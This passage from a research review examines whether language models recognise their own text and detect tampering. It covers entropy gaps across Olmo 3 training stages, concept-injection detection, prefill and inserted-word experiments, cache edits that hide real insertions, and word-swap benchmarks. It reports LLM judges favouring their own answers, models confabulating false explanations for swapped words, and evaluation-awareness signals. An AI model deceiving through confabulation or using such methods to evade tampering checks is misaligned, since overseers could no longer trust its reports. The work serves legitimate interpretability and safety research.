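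## Measurements at successive stages of training

The arguments about SFT and RL lead to different predictions about when a model starts to treat its own text differently from other text. If SFT teaches a model to accept words it did not write in its own turn, there should be little or no difference after SFT. If a model has to train on its own samples to recognize them, the difference should first appear in RL. The saved checkpoints of Olmo 3 make it possible to test both predictions.

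### Olmo 3 after each stage

Asvin G. and Lindsey used four checkpoints of the version with 32 billion weights: the base model, then the model after SFT, after DPO, and after RL on problems with checkable answers. Each checkpoint read its own answers to the 20 questions from the cross-reading experiment, along with the answers of the five models in that experiment. They placed the answers in the assistant turn, in the user's turn, and in plain text without chat formatting, and compared each checkpoint's average entropy on its own answers with its average on the other models' answers.

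| Checkpoint | Own answers in the assistant turn | Own answers in the user's turn | Own answers without chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | About the same entropy as others' | About the same | About the same |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| After RL | Lower, by a little more | Lower, by more | Lower, by more |

Both the reader and the text change from one row to the next. The DPO checkpoint, for example, reads answers it wrote itself. If DPO made those answers more formulaic, any reader might find them easier to predict, in any format. The researchers controlled for this with Llama, whose base model was no more certain on the tuned model's answers than on answers from other sources. For Olmo, each checkpoint read only its own answers and those of the five outside models. Having every checkpoint read every other checkpoint's answers would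 show how much of each change comes from the reader. The result also rests on one model and 20 ordinary questions.

### Training on other models' text was enough

The two stages that produced the gap used almost none of Olmo's own writing. The SFT answers came mainly from other models. For the reasoning version, Ettinger and colleagues built the DPO data from 200,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the better answer and a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights wrote the worse one. So a model can come to predict its own text with more certainty than other models' text before it has trained on any of its own samples.

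The result also contradicts the simple version of the argument about SFT. In that stage, Olmo was trained on assistant turns written by other models, yet the gap first appeared in the assistant turn. The argument may still hold for SFT on varied human answers.

Another gap is that the five outside models do not include QwQ-32B, which wrote most of Olmo's SFT answers. After SFT, QwQ-32B's writing should be about as familiar to Olmo as any text can be. If the SFT checkpoint were just as certain on new answers by QwQ-32B as on its own, the effect would be a response to familiar text, whoever wrote it.

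RL is the only stage that trains on Olmo's own samples, and it widened the gap only modestly. It widened the gap most outside the assistant turn, which is odd because RL trains the model only on the assistant's words. One possible reason is that entropy in the assistant turn was already low and could not fall much further.

### The cascade explanation

Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade to explain why SFT was enough. Post-training, the stages after pretraining, makes the model more confident in the assistant turn, and the low-surprisal words it then writes there make it even more confident.

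By their fitted formula, a cascade can occur only if the sampling temperature is low or β stays negative beyond the first token of a reply. If the toy model sampled at temperature 0.5, with β at zero and a sensitivity of 0.3, its entropy would fall by about 0.1 nats at the next step.

The same formula can produce a gap without any cascade. It is enough for the model to be more confident in the assistant turn, because other writers' words there are then more surprising and raise its uncertainty more. This also explains why the gap after SFT was confined to that turn.

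Neither version explains why the SFT checkpoint was *less* certain on its own answers in the other two formats. SFT trains predictions only in the assistant turn, so one guess is that elsewhere the model still predicts much as the base model did, while its answers have taken on a style that was rare in the base model's training data. For the later change, Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that DPO spreads the effect to other formats because it rewards preferred answers rather than accurate prediction. They say they can't fully explain why off-policy methods are enough, and that on-policy RL could still produce a different kind of recognition from the one they measured.

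### Reporting a planted concept

A second ability, reporting that someone has altered the model's activations, appeared one stage later. To test for it, Macar and colleagues made a pattern for a concept such as bread by taking the model's internal state after "Tell me about bread" and subtracting its average state after 100 unrelated words. They told the model that a researcher would plant a thought in half of the trials. They then either added the pattern to one layer or left the network unchanged, and asked the model whether it detected anything. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged the replies.

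The score is the share of planted trials in which the model said yes, minus the share of untouched trials in which it said yes. A model that says yes at random scores zero. The researchers measured this score for the released checkpoints of Olmo 3.1 32B. The base model and the SFT checkpoint often claimed to detect a thought when none had been planted. The DPO checkpoint almost never did, and it scored 9.8 points, so it detected roughly one planted concept in ten.

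The stages differ in their data as well as their method, so the researchers also trained the SFT checkpoint further on 5,000 of the developers' preference pairs, changing only the method.

| Further training of the SFT checkpoint | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| SFT on the better answers | −13.5 |
| SFT on the worse answers | −16.2 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| Another loss that compares the two answers | +14.3 |
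| DPO, better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO, better and worse swapped | −21.8 |

The important difference between SFT and DPO seems to be that DPO compares answers. SFT lowers the surprisal of one answer. DPO trains on a pair, with the loss −ln σ(k·(Δb − Δw)), where Δb and Δw are the amounts by which training has raised the log-probability of the better and the worse answer, k is a setting, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69. With k at 0.1, as in the main runs, it falls to 0.31 once Δb − Δw reaches 10 nats. The model can widen this gap by making the worse answer more surprising, which SFT never rewards.

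The effect is small and depends on the settings. With k at 0.5, Olmo's score was about zero. When the researchers applied DPO to the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the best score was 4.6, while Google's tuned version scored 38.2, so something else in Google's training must matter a great deal. The judge counted a yes only if the reply was coherent. A planted pattern strong enough to garble the reply would therefore reduce correct detections without reducing false alarms, which may be why several scores are negative.

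Post-training may add, among other things, a tendency to answer "no". In Gemma, Macar and colleagues found features late in the network that favor "no" by default. Signs of a planted pattern suppress these features. When the researchers reset the features to their ordinary values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The most important feature showed this behavior much less clearly in the base model.

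Planting a pattern changes the network but leaves the text identical to that of untouched trials, so the words give the model no clue, whereas inserting text changes only the words. The experiments also measured different outcomes. The Olmo experiment measured how certain the model's predictions were, while this one required the model to make a statement. A model could therefore acquire one ability at SFT and the other at DPO without contradiction.

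The two signals may still overlap. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald proposed that a pattern planted in the network makes the ordinary text around it look unlikely, and that the model infers from this that something is wrong. Macar and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the detections. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) also questions whether a model that detects a planted concept represents its own state or just reacts to an irregularity and reports it. If the model is just reacting to an irregularity, DPO might also help it report a surprising word, but these experiments did not test that on inserted text.

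### Later checkpoint studies

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, later followed a different judgment through the same kinds of training, asking models with 4 to 12 billion weights whether a person or an AI wrote each German text. The score, d′, measures how far apart a model's answers place the two kinds of text. Zero is chance, and a negative score means that the model rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On textbook summaries, scores fell at SFT from −0.12 to −0.50 for Olmo 2 and from +0.43 to −0.04 for Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model. Neither score changed much in the later stages.

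The models had the information, since simple classifiers that read their internal states reached a median d′ of 3.70 on the same summaries. So SFT, the stage at which Olmo 3 began to predict its own text with more certainty, made some models' stated judgments about authorship worse. The comparison is loose because these were smaller models judging whether a human or an AI had written a text, and none of them had written the texts. The decline was also uneven. Averaged over three kinds of text, the final versions of Olmo 2 and the reasoning Olmo 3 scored only 0.10 and 0.06 below their base models.

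Laubrock also trained Olmo 2 on authorship directly during SFT, by including about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news articles among 20,000 ordinary conversations. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but were reversed on chat messages. It had apparently learned the features of AI-written news, some of which indicate human writing in chat. Developers who fine-tune models to disown inserted answers could run into the same problem.

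Evaluation awareness, a model's sense that it is being tested, shows a similar gap between a model's internal signals and what it says. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for the direction in Olmo's internal states that best separates tests from ordinary use. This direction was almost identical after SFT, DPO and RL, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. The base model's direction was noticeably different, with a similarity of 0.72 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.83 for the 32-billion one. Post-training made the signal easier to read from the network, but had a smaller effect on how strongly the signal was connected to what the model wrote. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so the signal could still have grown stronger in later stages.

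### Data, order and entropy

Nobody has yet run the checkpoint experiments on models that went through SFT on human answers or on the models' own answers. Olmo's SFT data contain very little of either. A direct test would be to train copies of one base model on answers by people, by another model and by the copy itself, then measure the entropy gap and the planted-concept score in each. Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment with Llama came close to this, but they didn't measure the entropy gap or the planted-concept score.

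The choice of data could easily change the result. The developers of Olmo 3 started SFT for the direct-answer version from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, so "after SFT" covers two rounds for the direct-answer version. Karouzos and colleagues found that the second round, whose answers came from more sources, restored a median 40% of the diversity that the first had removed.

Another problem is that each stage starts from the model the last one produced. DPO may have spread the entropy gap to other formats only because SFT had already created it in the assistant turn. Macar and colleagues tested this for planted concepts by applying DPO straight to Olmo's base model, which still scored 8.4. There is no such run for the entropy gap. The 7-billion-weight Olmo models that went from pretraining directly to RL would allow one, although the gap tends to be smaller at that size.

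Which stage matters most may also depend on the model's size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor as Olmo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-weight model, it fell by 42.3% at SFT and 20.5% at DPO. In the 13-billion-weight model, it fell by 14.9% at SFT and 25.6% at DPO.

These drops in branching factor also make it hard to interpret a change in entropy as recognition, because sharper predictions alone could have produced Olmo 3's gap. A model's statements about whether it wrote a text aren't an exact measure of authorship either. In tests by G., Llama 3.1 70B claimed to have written its base model's short summaries about as often as it claimed its own.

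## What a model relies on when asked whether it wrote something

When asked whether it wrote a text, a model could rely on how surprising the text is, its style or quality, or whether it matches what the model had been about to write. Where the text appears also matters. If it is in the model's own turn, the model has already processed the question that the text answers, and the cache still holds traces of the answer it was going to give. If a researcher pastes the text into the user's turn and asks who wrote it, the model had not been preparing such an answer. Surprise seems to matter much less for text in the model's own turn than for pasted text.

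### A word the model did not mean to say

A stored intention is a model's representation, formed before it answers, of what it is about to say. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models consult their stored intentions. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, then filled in the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

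To answer correctly, a model needs an estimate of how likely it was to say "bread". As with surprise in general, it could recompute that estimate or look up the prediction it had already made.

To test whether the earlier states mattered, Lindsey added a pattern representing bread to them at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted reply, and left the text unchanged. The pattern was of the same kind that Macar and colleagues planted in Olmo. It comes from a moment when the model is about to talk about bread, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a plan to say the word. The model now said that it had meant "bread" and made up a reason why bread had come to mind, but then noticed that the reason was bizarre and backed away from it. With another word, the made-up reason was more plausible and the model stuck to it.

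Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and an inserted word and measured the "apology rate", the share of replies that called the word an accident. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the replies. Replies that first claimed the word and then took that back did not count as apologies, which makes the effect look somewhat larger.

Planting the matching concept lowered the apology rate. As a control, Lindsey planted an unrelated word's concept to test whether any interference would lower it. Planting the matching concept later, during the question about whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the reply. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the planted pattern had overwritten it. Apologies dropped most in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and less in many of the other Claude models.

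In Opus 4.1, planting worked best in a layer slightly more than halfway through the network. When Lindsey asked the model whether it detected a planted thought, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through, and planting there did not make the model accept an inserted word. This suggests that the two abilities use different mechanisms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) give another reason to separate them in *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*. The large open models they tested could often tell that something was wrong without being able to name the planted concept, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Accepting an inserted word, by contrast, depended on planting the right concept.

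### Objections to the inserted-word experiment

In the follow-up post on the "expectation-result flow", kindgracekind objected that the planted concept might change only the model's later report, not its reaction when the word first appeared. The post proposes a test that does not intervene on the network. A model would generate text after a meaningless prefix, such as a few spaces, and then try to detect insertions in that text with the prefix removed. If its detection got worse, the match between its expectations and the actual words had probably been helping it detect insertions.

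This test may not show which method the model used. A model that rereads its own text without the prefix forms its predictions again, and a few missing spaces should hardly change them, so they would still match the words. The model might therefore detect insertions equally well whichever method it used.

A more serious difficulty for the question of surprise is that planting bread in the states for the sentence probably also makes "bread" a more likely reply. The model could then accept the word because it is less surprising, without consulting any intention. The experiment changes the plan and the surprise together, so it can't show which one the model used.

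The wording of the question also matters. A model that calls "bread" an accident is denying that it intended the word, but it may still think it wrote the word by mistake. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) forces models to begin their replies with fixed phrases such as "Sure, here is". It judges whether a model says it intended the output separately from whether the model says somebody tampered with it, and only the tampering question is about authorship.

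Even so, the inserted-word experiment is evidence that a model's report can depend on its earlier internal state. Lindsey calls a report "grounded" if it would change when the state it describes changes. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post about a replication with open models, accepts that models' reports about planted concepts are accurate and grounded in limited cases. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights can detect and identify concepts that researchers planted in its earlier context.

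### Concordance heads

A network could check a word against a stored intention in a single step of attention. When a head compares a query with a key, the resulting score determines how much it copies from the earlier token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break this score down into pairs of features, which are directions in the network's states that correspond to recognizable concepts:

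score ≈ Σ aᵢ · bⱼ · mᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is in the current token's state, bⱼ is how active feature j is in the earlier token's state, and mᵢⱼ is the weight the head has learned for that pair. The sum covers all pairs and leaves a small remainder. If the weight for "yellow" and "banana" is positive, the head will tend to attend from "yellow" to an earlier "banana".

They found this when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to whether bananas are yellow. Some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended to "banana" when the stated color was right. Others, called discordance heads, attended to it when the color was wrong, as with "red". The two groups passed on different signals, which led to "yes" or "no". They found no clear evidence for the method they had expected, in which the model works out the banana's color and then compares it with the stated one.

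Kamath and colleagues then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the heads' queries. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear signs that the model had first calculated the answer. Changing a no to a yes took a stronger intervention than changing a yes to a no. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of the statement, and that all of them must find a match before the model answers yes. They call their account of these heads preliminary.

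Lindsey proposes that concordance heads could explain the inserted-word result. The query would represent the word in the model's turn, "bread", the key would represent the word the model had intended, and the heads would measure how well the two match. Checking whether recent words were likely also helps a model predict how uncertain the next ones are. The check might be especially useful to a trained assistant, because attackers often use prefills. No one has yet located the heads that do this in the inserted-word experiment, so the proposal remains a guess.

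### Changing the question after the answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey changed the stored intention without changing the surprise. They let Llama 3.1 70B process a whole answer normally, then changed what its cache held about the user's question, so any surprise the network had registered while processing the answer stayed the same.

They used the eight pairs of open and specific prompts from the haggis experiment. They told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, look for signs of this, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". The instructions suggested signs such as unnatural phrasing or an abrupt change of style, but did not mention the choice of topic.

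When the model writes its analysis, its attention heads read the cached keys and values for the user's question. The researchers overwrote these with the ones computed from the other prompt in the pair. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so the entries line up. The researchers left the visible text and the cached entries for the answer unchanged.

In one direction, this created false alarms. Llama chose a food freely, wrote about it and correctly concluded that nobody else had written its opening. When the researchers replaced the cached question with the one about haggis, the model concluded that its answer had been prefilled. They produced false alarms in all eight domains, but only by trying several starting points for the replacement. Starting from the first token the model generated worked in only five, perhaps partly because a model with the haggis question in its cache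 from the start writes about haggis, which leaves no mismatch to detect. According to a figure caption in the paper, every starting point gives the same result, which does not fit this count.

In the other direction, the replacement hid a real insertion. The researchers began the answer to the open question with "Haggis is", which the model flagged as prefilled, then replaced the cached question with one about haggis to match. They tested this in the five domains (food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology) where short insertions of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection. Before the replacement, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 for chemical elements.

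The same kind of interference made the model suspicious in one case and removed its suspicion in the other, so general damage to the cache can't explain both results. The timing also answers part of kindgracekind's objection, though not in the way Lindsey's original experiment would have needed. The replacement still worked when it began as late as the start of the model's analysis, so the comparison happens just before the model gives its verdict. This result doesn't show how the model reacts to an insertion when nobody asks about it.

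### Verdicts without the surprise directions

These results suggest that surprise doesn't decide the verdict. In the hidden insertions, the network had processed "Haggis is" after the open question, and any surprise it registered was still in the cache, but the verdict changed to "not prefilled". In the false alarms, the model had sampled the whole answer itself, so the opening was no more surprising than its own words usually are, but it still answered "prefilled".

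Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the replacement affected the verdict through the internal directions that track surprise and entropy, which come from the curves they had found by sorting the model's states. At each layer, they computed the difference between what attention would deliver from the original question and from its replacement. They split this difference into the part along the surprise and entropy directions and the remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict as it had been before the replacement, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect.

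This is good evidence that the comparison with the question does not use those directions, but the network might still use surprise in other ways. It might represent surprise in a form that the sorted averages miss. The test also covered only information from the user's question, not the states for the answer's own tokens. The remaining probability of 0.16 for chemical elements may come from other cues, possibly including surprise.

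The replaced entries also may not act as an intention. Replacing "Think of a food" with "Describe haggis" changes the question itself, so the model could flag an answer about some other food simply because it is off topic. Relevance can't be the whole explanation, because the unaltered model flagged "Haggis is", which is a relevant opening when the question allows any food. But relevance might explain much of the replacement's effect. To separate relevance from intention, researchers could keep the question open and change only the food the model was about to choose, perhaps by planting a concept as Lindsey did.

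The evidence so far comes from a single model and eight pairs of prompts. The second test used five domains where the model was already good at detecting short insertions, so the result describes how detection works when it succeeds.

### A likelihood judgment about content

Comparing an answer with a stored intention is still a way of estimating how likely the model was to write it. What differs is the thing whose likelihood the model estimates. The surprisal of an answer that names a topic splits into two parts:

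−ln p(answer) = −ln p(topic) − ln p(wording given the topic)

In the earlier example, where the model would name haggis one time in a hundred, the topic's 4.6 nats of surprise were too few to stand out from the chance variation in the wording. A test that compares the topic with the plan avoids this problem because it ignores the wording. The test also works at the end of the text, since the topic is as easy to identify from the last paragraph as from the first word.

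To judge whether an opening was inserted, a model has to compare how likely it was to write that opening with how likely someone was to insert it. Asvin G. and Lindsey's instructions gave the model part of the second likelihood by putting the chance of an insertion at 50%. Suppose the model would choose haggis one time in a hundred and guessed that a researcher inserting an opening would choose it one time in ten. The probability of an insertion would then be about 91%. If the opening instead named the model's favorite food, which it chooses 80% of the time, and the guess about the researcher were still one in ten, the probability would be only 11%. Apart from the 50%, these numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that the model does such arithmetic, but comparing topics could approximate it.

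The content check has the opposite weakness to token-by-token surprise. An intruder who writes about the model's favorite food in a very different style would pass it. To catch the intruder, the model would have to use the wording, through surprise or knowledge of its own style. The original basil example remains unsettled, because "trombone" conflicts with the model's next-word prediction rather than its choice of topic.

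### When perplexity would have helped

Researchers often test self-recognition by pasting a text into the prompt and asking the model whether it wrote it. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) used news summaries, short answers from the Dolly collection, and continuations of documents from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), such as Reddit posts and the EU's AI Act. The prompt included the instructions and the article or opening that the writer had worked from, so the model had the context it needed to estimate how likely a text was. They cut the texts to the same length after finding that the model was using length as a clue.

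The table compares three measures for pairs of texts, one by the model and one by a person, with perplexity measured under the model itself. The first is how often the model's own text had the lower perplexity, which is how often a rule based on perplexity alone would be right. The second is how often the model gave a higher probability of "yes, I wrote this" to its own text than to the human one. The third is the correlation between the difference in perplexity between the two texts and how strongly the model claimed its own text over the other.

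| Texts | Perplexity rule correct | Model's "yes" or "no" answers correct | Correlation with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 80% | 57% | 0.04 |
| BBC summaries | 54% | 61% | −0.01 |
| Dolly answers | 64% | 52% | 0.06 |
| SAD continuations | 99% | 66% | −0.04 |

The perplexity columns come from a version of the task in which the model chose between two texts, so the comparison with the "yes" or "no" answers is rough. A model that relied on perplexity would claim the texts that surprised it less, so the correlation between perplexity and claiming a text would be strongly negative. The correlations were close to zero, and across all the comparisons, including those with texts from other models, most were positive and none was larger than 0.16. In most cases the model would have done better by using perplexity, and Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that it was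 valuable information the model wasn't using.

The base version of the model was right about half the time on the single-text task, no better than guessing. Before the researchers equalized the lengths of the texts, the model's own summaries were longer than the human ones. The base model used length to decide, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else, while the chat model correctly attributed them to itself. Ackerman and Panickssery infer that the chat model learned during post-training what its own output looks like.

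They also found a direction in the chat model's states that affects whether it claims to have written a text. They found it by comparing the model's states when it correctly claimed a text with its states when it correctly attributed one to someone else. Adding this direction about halfway through the network could make the model claim every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny every text. Removing the direction cut the share of texts the model claimed from about half to under 30%. Adding it only to the tokens of a text, and not to the answer, made the model more likely to claim that text.

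The texts that activated this direction most were cheerful and conversational, and those at the opposite end were unpleasant or technically complex. The direction may therefore represent how much a text sounds like a friendly assistant, which helps distinguish the model's writing from a journalist's but not from another assistant's. The model could mostly no longer tell its own texts from those of other AI models when the lengths were equalized.

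Perplexity isn't always informative, either. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) compares perplexity with classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, using news summaries, and the classifiers did better throughout. When perplexity was measured without the prompt that had produced the summaries, it was not reliably better than chance for Llama models, and for the 8-billion-weight Ministral 3, human summaries tended to have lower perplexity than the model's own. A model that used raw surprise to judge a short text out of context would often be wrong, so training may do little to encourage this.

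### Judges that prefer unsurprising text

Perplexity has a clearer effect when a model judges which of two answers is better, where models tend to prefer their own. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity under the judge and compared the judge's choices with people's. Every model they tested was more affected by this difference than people were. They then separately analyzed pairs with and without the judge's own answer. The results suggested that judges favor low-perplexity answers whoever wrote them, and that a judge's own answers benefit because they usually have low perplexity for it.

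That may overstate the role of perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that judges' preferences between answers in different languages had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at the same perplexity difference, judges were more inclined to choose an English answer if the other one was in Chinese.

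These preferences could affect verdicts about authorship through judgments of quality. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that models tend to claim text as their own when they judge it to be of higher quality. If low perplexity makes a text seem better, surprise could influence the verdict even if the model doesn't treat it as a sign of authorship. The near-zero correlations in Llama 3 8B suggest that this effect is weak in that model. Conversely, *Self-Generated Text Recognition* finds that training a model to recognize its own text can bias it when it later acts as a judge.

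Other cues can change a model's verdict. When Wang and colleagues had a different model rephrase the reasoning they inserted, Claude models flagged the insertions much more often. Models had more trouble detecting insertions that imitated their own replies. These results suggest that style is a major cue. Wang and colleagues also found that some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim transcripts of software tasks as their own when the task had succeeded. In other transcripts, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to one model's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign of another author, and removing them changed its answers.

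### The Assistant and 22 characters

The best evidence that a model relies on surprise when asked whether it wrote something comes from Llama 3.1 70B. G. had the model play 22 characters, from a librarian to a dragon, and summarize the same 30 news articles as each character, in one sentence per article. G. then showed the model the summaries without any character instruction, so that it was playing its default Assistant, and asked whether it had written them. On average, it gave the librarian's summaries a 0.89 probability of being its own, and the pirate's 0.05.

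For each character, G. measured an entropy gap, which is the model's average entropy when it read the character's summaries as the Assistant minus its average entropy when it read them in character. Across the 22 characters, the gap had a correlation of −0.81 with the probability that the Assistant claimed the summaries, so the Assistant tended not to claim summaries that it found much harder to predict than the character did.

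This doesn't necessarily mean that the model calculates such a gap. Half of the gap depends on the model's entropy under the character's instruction, which the Assistant doesn't have when it gives its verdict. G. also measured how far the model's early internal states under each character's instruction were from its states as the Assistant. This distance predicted the claims slightly better (correlation −0.88). Unusual characters differ from the Assistant in vocabulary, tone and predictability at once, so comparing 22 of them can't show which difference the model relies on.

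As mentioned earlier, Llama denies that it wrote famous passages, which shows that it doesn't rely on predictability alone. It could reach this answer with a likelihood ratio if it compared itself with the known author, who is at least as likely a source. G. found that Llama is good at recognizing famous authors from short extracts, and that the process it uses shares features with the one it uses to recognize itself. Llama could also simply remember who wrote the passage.

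The claims that characters make about each other are harder to explain by similarity. When the model played the pirate, it gave the dragon's summaries a 0.97 probability of being its own, but when it played the dragon, it gave the pirate's summaries only 0.30. Similarity between two voices would be the same in both directions, so the difference fits better with the earlier finding that distinctive characters seem to judge a text against a third voice, the Assistant. This comparison predicted claims poorly for characters close to the Assistant, such as the professor and the librarian. For them, the simpler gap between reader and writer predicted the claims well.

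G. tested how well this pattern generalizes by predicting each character's claims from a rule fitted to the others. The predictions correlated at 0.47 with the actual claims, so they captured about a fifth of the variation. G. also tried the base model as the comparison voice for the Assistant-like characters, and it ranked between 11th and 19th of the candidates.

### Steering the words before the text

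In the steering experiment mentioned earlier, G. pushed the model's early and middle layers toward more or less uncertainty about upcoming words. The test used 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people. Without steering, the model's average probability that it had written a summary was 0.85 for its own and 0.16 for the human ones. The table shows the results at the strongest settings.

| Tokens that G. steered | Toward certainty | Toward uncertainty |
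|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.99 for its own, 0.99 for human | 0.05 for its own, 0.05 for human |
| Only those before the summary | Little change for its own, 0.71 for human | Lower |
| Only the summary itself | 0.06 for its own, still low for human | 0.06 for its own, still low for human |

Pushing the summary's own tokens strongly toward either certainty or surprise made the model deny writing its own summaries. If the verdict depended on the surprise at each word, a push toward certainty should have made the model claim more summaries as its own. One explanation is that the push made the text look unfamiliar. The result would also fit a check that succeeds only if several heads all pass, as Kamath and colleagues suggest for true statements, since any distortion could make one of them fail.

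Pushing the tokens before the summary changed the verdict in the expected direction. G. suggests that the model uses its running average of entropy to decide. The result could also reflect a change in how willing the model is to say "me". The strongest push toward certainty across all tokens made the model claim human summaries as readily as its own, so it could no longer tell them apart. A cue that helped it identify the author should have raised its claims mainly for texts that resembled its own.

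Natural variation in these signals also predicts verdicts less well than the steering results suggest. Across 100 summaries written by the model or by people, the best internal measure of recent surprise correlated with the verdict at about 0.58, and the best measure of entropy at about 0.47. G. concludes that the verdict depends on several partly overlapping cues and that no single direction carries most of the information.

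### Why the findings differ

Wataoka and colleagues found that perplexity drives judges' preferences, while Ackerman and Panickssery found that it barely affects claims of authorship. To explain this disagreement, Asvin G. and Lindsey propose that perplexity is closely related to the drop in entropy on a model's own text, which is implicit recognition, while explicit verdicts use a separate mechanism. The cache experiment supports this for text in the model's own turn. It also makes sense that a preference between two answers would follow perplexity more closely than a claim of authorship, since a preference doesn't require judging who wrote the answers.

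G.'s steering results don't fit such a clean division, because steering along an entropy direction changed the model's explicit verdict. The location of the text may explain this. When the text is in the model's own turn, the model can compare it with the question and perhaps a plan in its cache. When someone shows the model a summary and asks who wrote it, the model may have to rely on how the text reads, including how predictable it is. The two experiments also intervened differently. G. steered strongly along a direction to see whether the verdict could change, whereas Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether information that already changed the verdict was carried along such directions. Strong steering could change a verdict that doesn't normally depend on the signal.

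Averaging explains some of the difference between the correlation of −0.81 and those near zero. G. averaged 30 summaries for each of 22 characters, which removes most of the variation between individual texts, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery compared single pairs of texts. The characters also differed far more than ordinary human and model summaries do, and G.'s model had 70 billion weights rather than 8 billion. Larger models show a larger entropy drop on their own text, so they may have a more useful signal.

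Researchers could test the explanation about location by showing one model the same texts in its own turn and in the user's, and running both interventions in each place. The texts would need to include insertions that match the model's choice of topic but not its wording. These would remove the cue that the cache experiment found, so the model would have to rely on surprise and style.

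## Tampering that models register but rarely report

When someone alters a model's turn, the model's later predictions usually change, but the model seldom says that anyone interfered. Four studies from June to August 2026 examined this in models' written output. They bear on the third premise, that surprise affects a model's behavior or verdicts, and on the fourth, that surprise is a sign of another author and not just of something odd.

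### One wrong word, over and over

In Cetoli's Sleight of Word benchmark, a program replaces every "the" as a model writes it. Cetoli had 19 open-weight models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion weights, answer 100 easy factual questions. The replacement words were the names of 100 everyday objects, including "hammock", "stapler" and "trombone". The software always chose the model's top-ranked token, so the model never produced an odd word by chance.

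Cetoli measured the surprisal of the eight tokens after each swapped word. In all 19 models, it was 0.06 to 0.54 nats per token higher than in the model's undisturbed answer to the same question. Each of those tokens was the model's top choice, so the rise means that the model had become less sure of its own next words. Asvin G. and Lindsey had seen an unlikely word have this effect in one model, and Cetoli found it in eight model families.

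The swap may not cause all of the rise. The word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, which is harder to guess than the average word, and Cetoli's baseline is the average over the whole undisturbed answer. Cetoli chose this baseline for speed and says a more thorough test would continue the unaltered text for eight tokens at each swap.

Three other models then judged each reply by majority vote. Depending on the model tested, 62% to 97% of replies became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the odd word, 12% to 48% still gave the correct answer, and 1% to 46% remarked that a word was out of place. Fewer than 0.1% of replies stated that someone or something had replaced a word. Qwen2.5 14B had the highest rate, at 1.3%.

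The two models whose surprisal rose most after the swaps seldom remarked on them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of replies. Mistral Small 24B had the second-largest rise, 0.40 nats, and remarked on it in 3%. Qwen2.5 14B had a smaller rise, 0.18 nats, but remarked on it in 46%. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the rise in surprisal and the rate of remarking, calculated from Cetoli's numbers, is about −0.2, which is no clear relationship in so small a group. This doesn't settle the third premise, because a model might still remark most often on the swaps that surprised it most, and the benchmark doesn't compare swaps within one model.

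The method also makes reporting difficult. The program kept replacing "the" while the model tried to explain itself, except where the word directly followed a quotation mark or similar punctuation. One Qwen model managed to write "Lantern is replaced with lantern, which is not a word." Replies also stopped at 256 tokens. A single swap followed by normal generation would give a model a better chance to report what had happened.

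### Typos, jokes and the user's mistake

The models that did remark on the odd word usually explained it wrongly. Asked how many letters the English alphabet has, Qwen2.5 14B attributed the word "doormat" in its own answer to a typo by the user. Qwen2.5 72B apologized for "Rowboat" and said it had meant to say "That's all!" Gemma 3 27B said it had put in "scarf" to be playful. Researchers call this confabulation, a plausible but false explanation given without any apparent intent to deceive. Even when Qwen2.5 14B wrote that "cello" stood for "alphabet", it wrongly located the substitution in the user's question.

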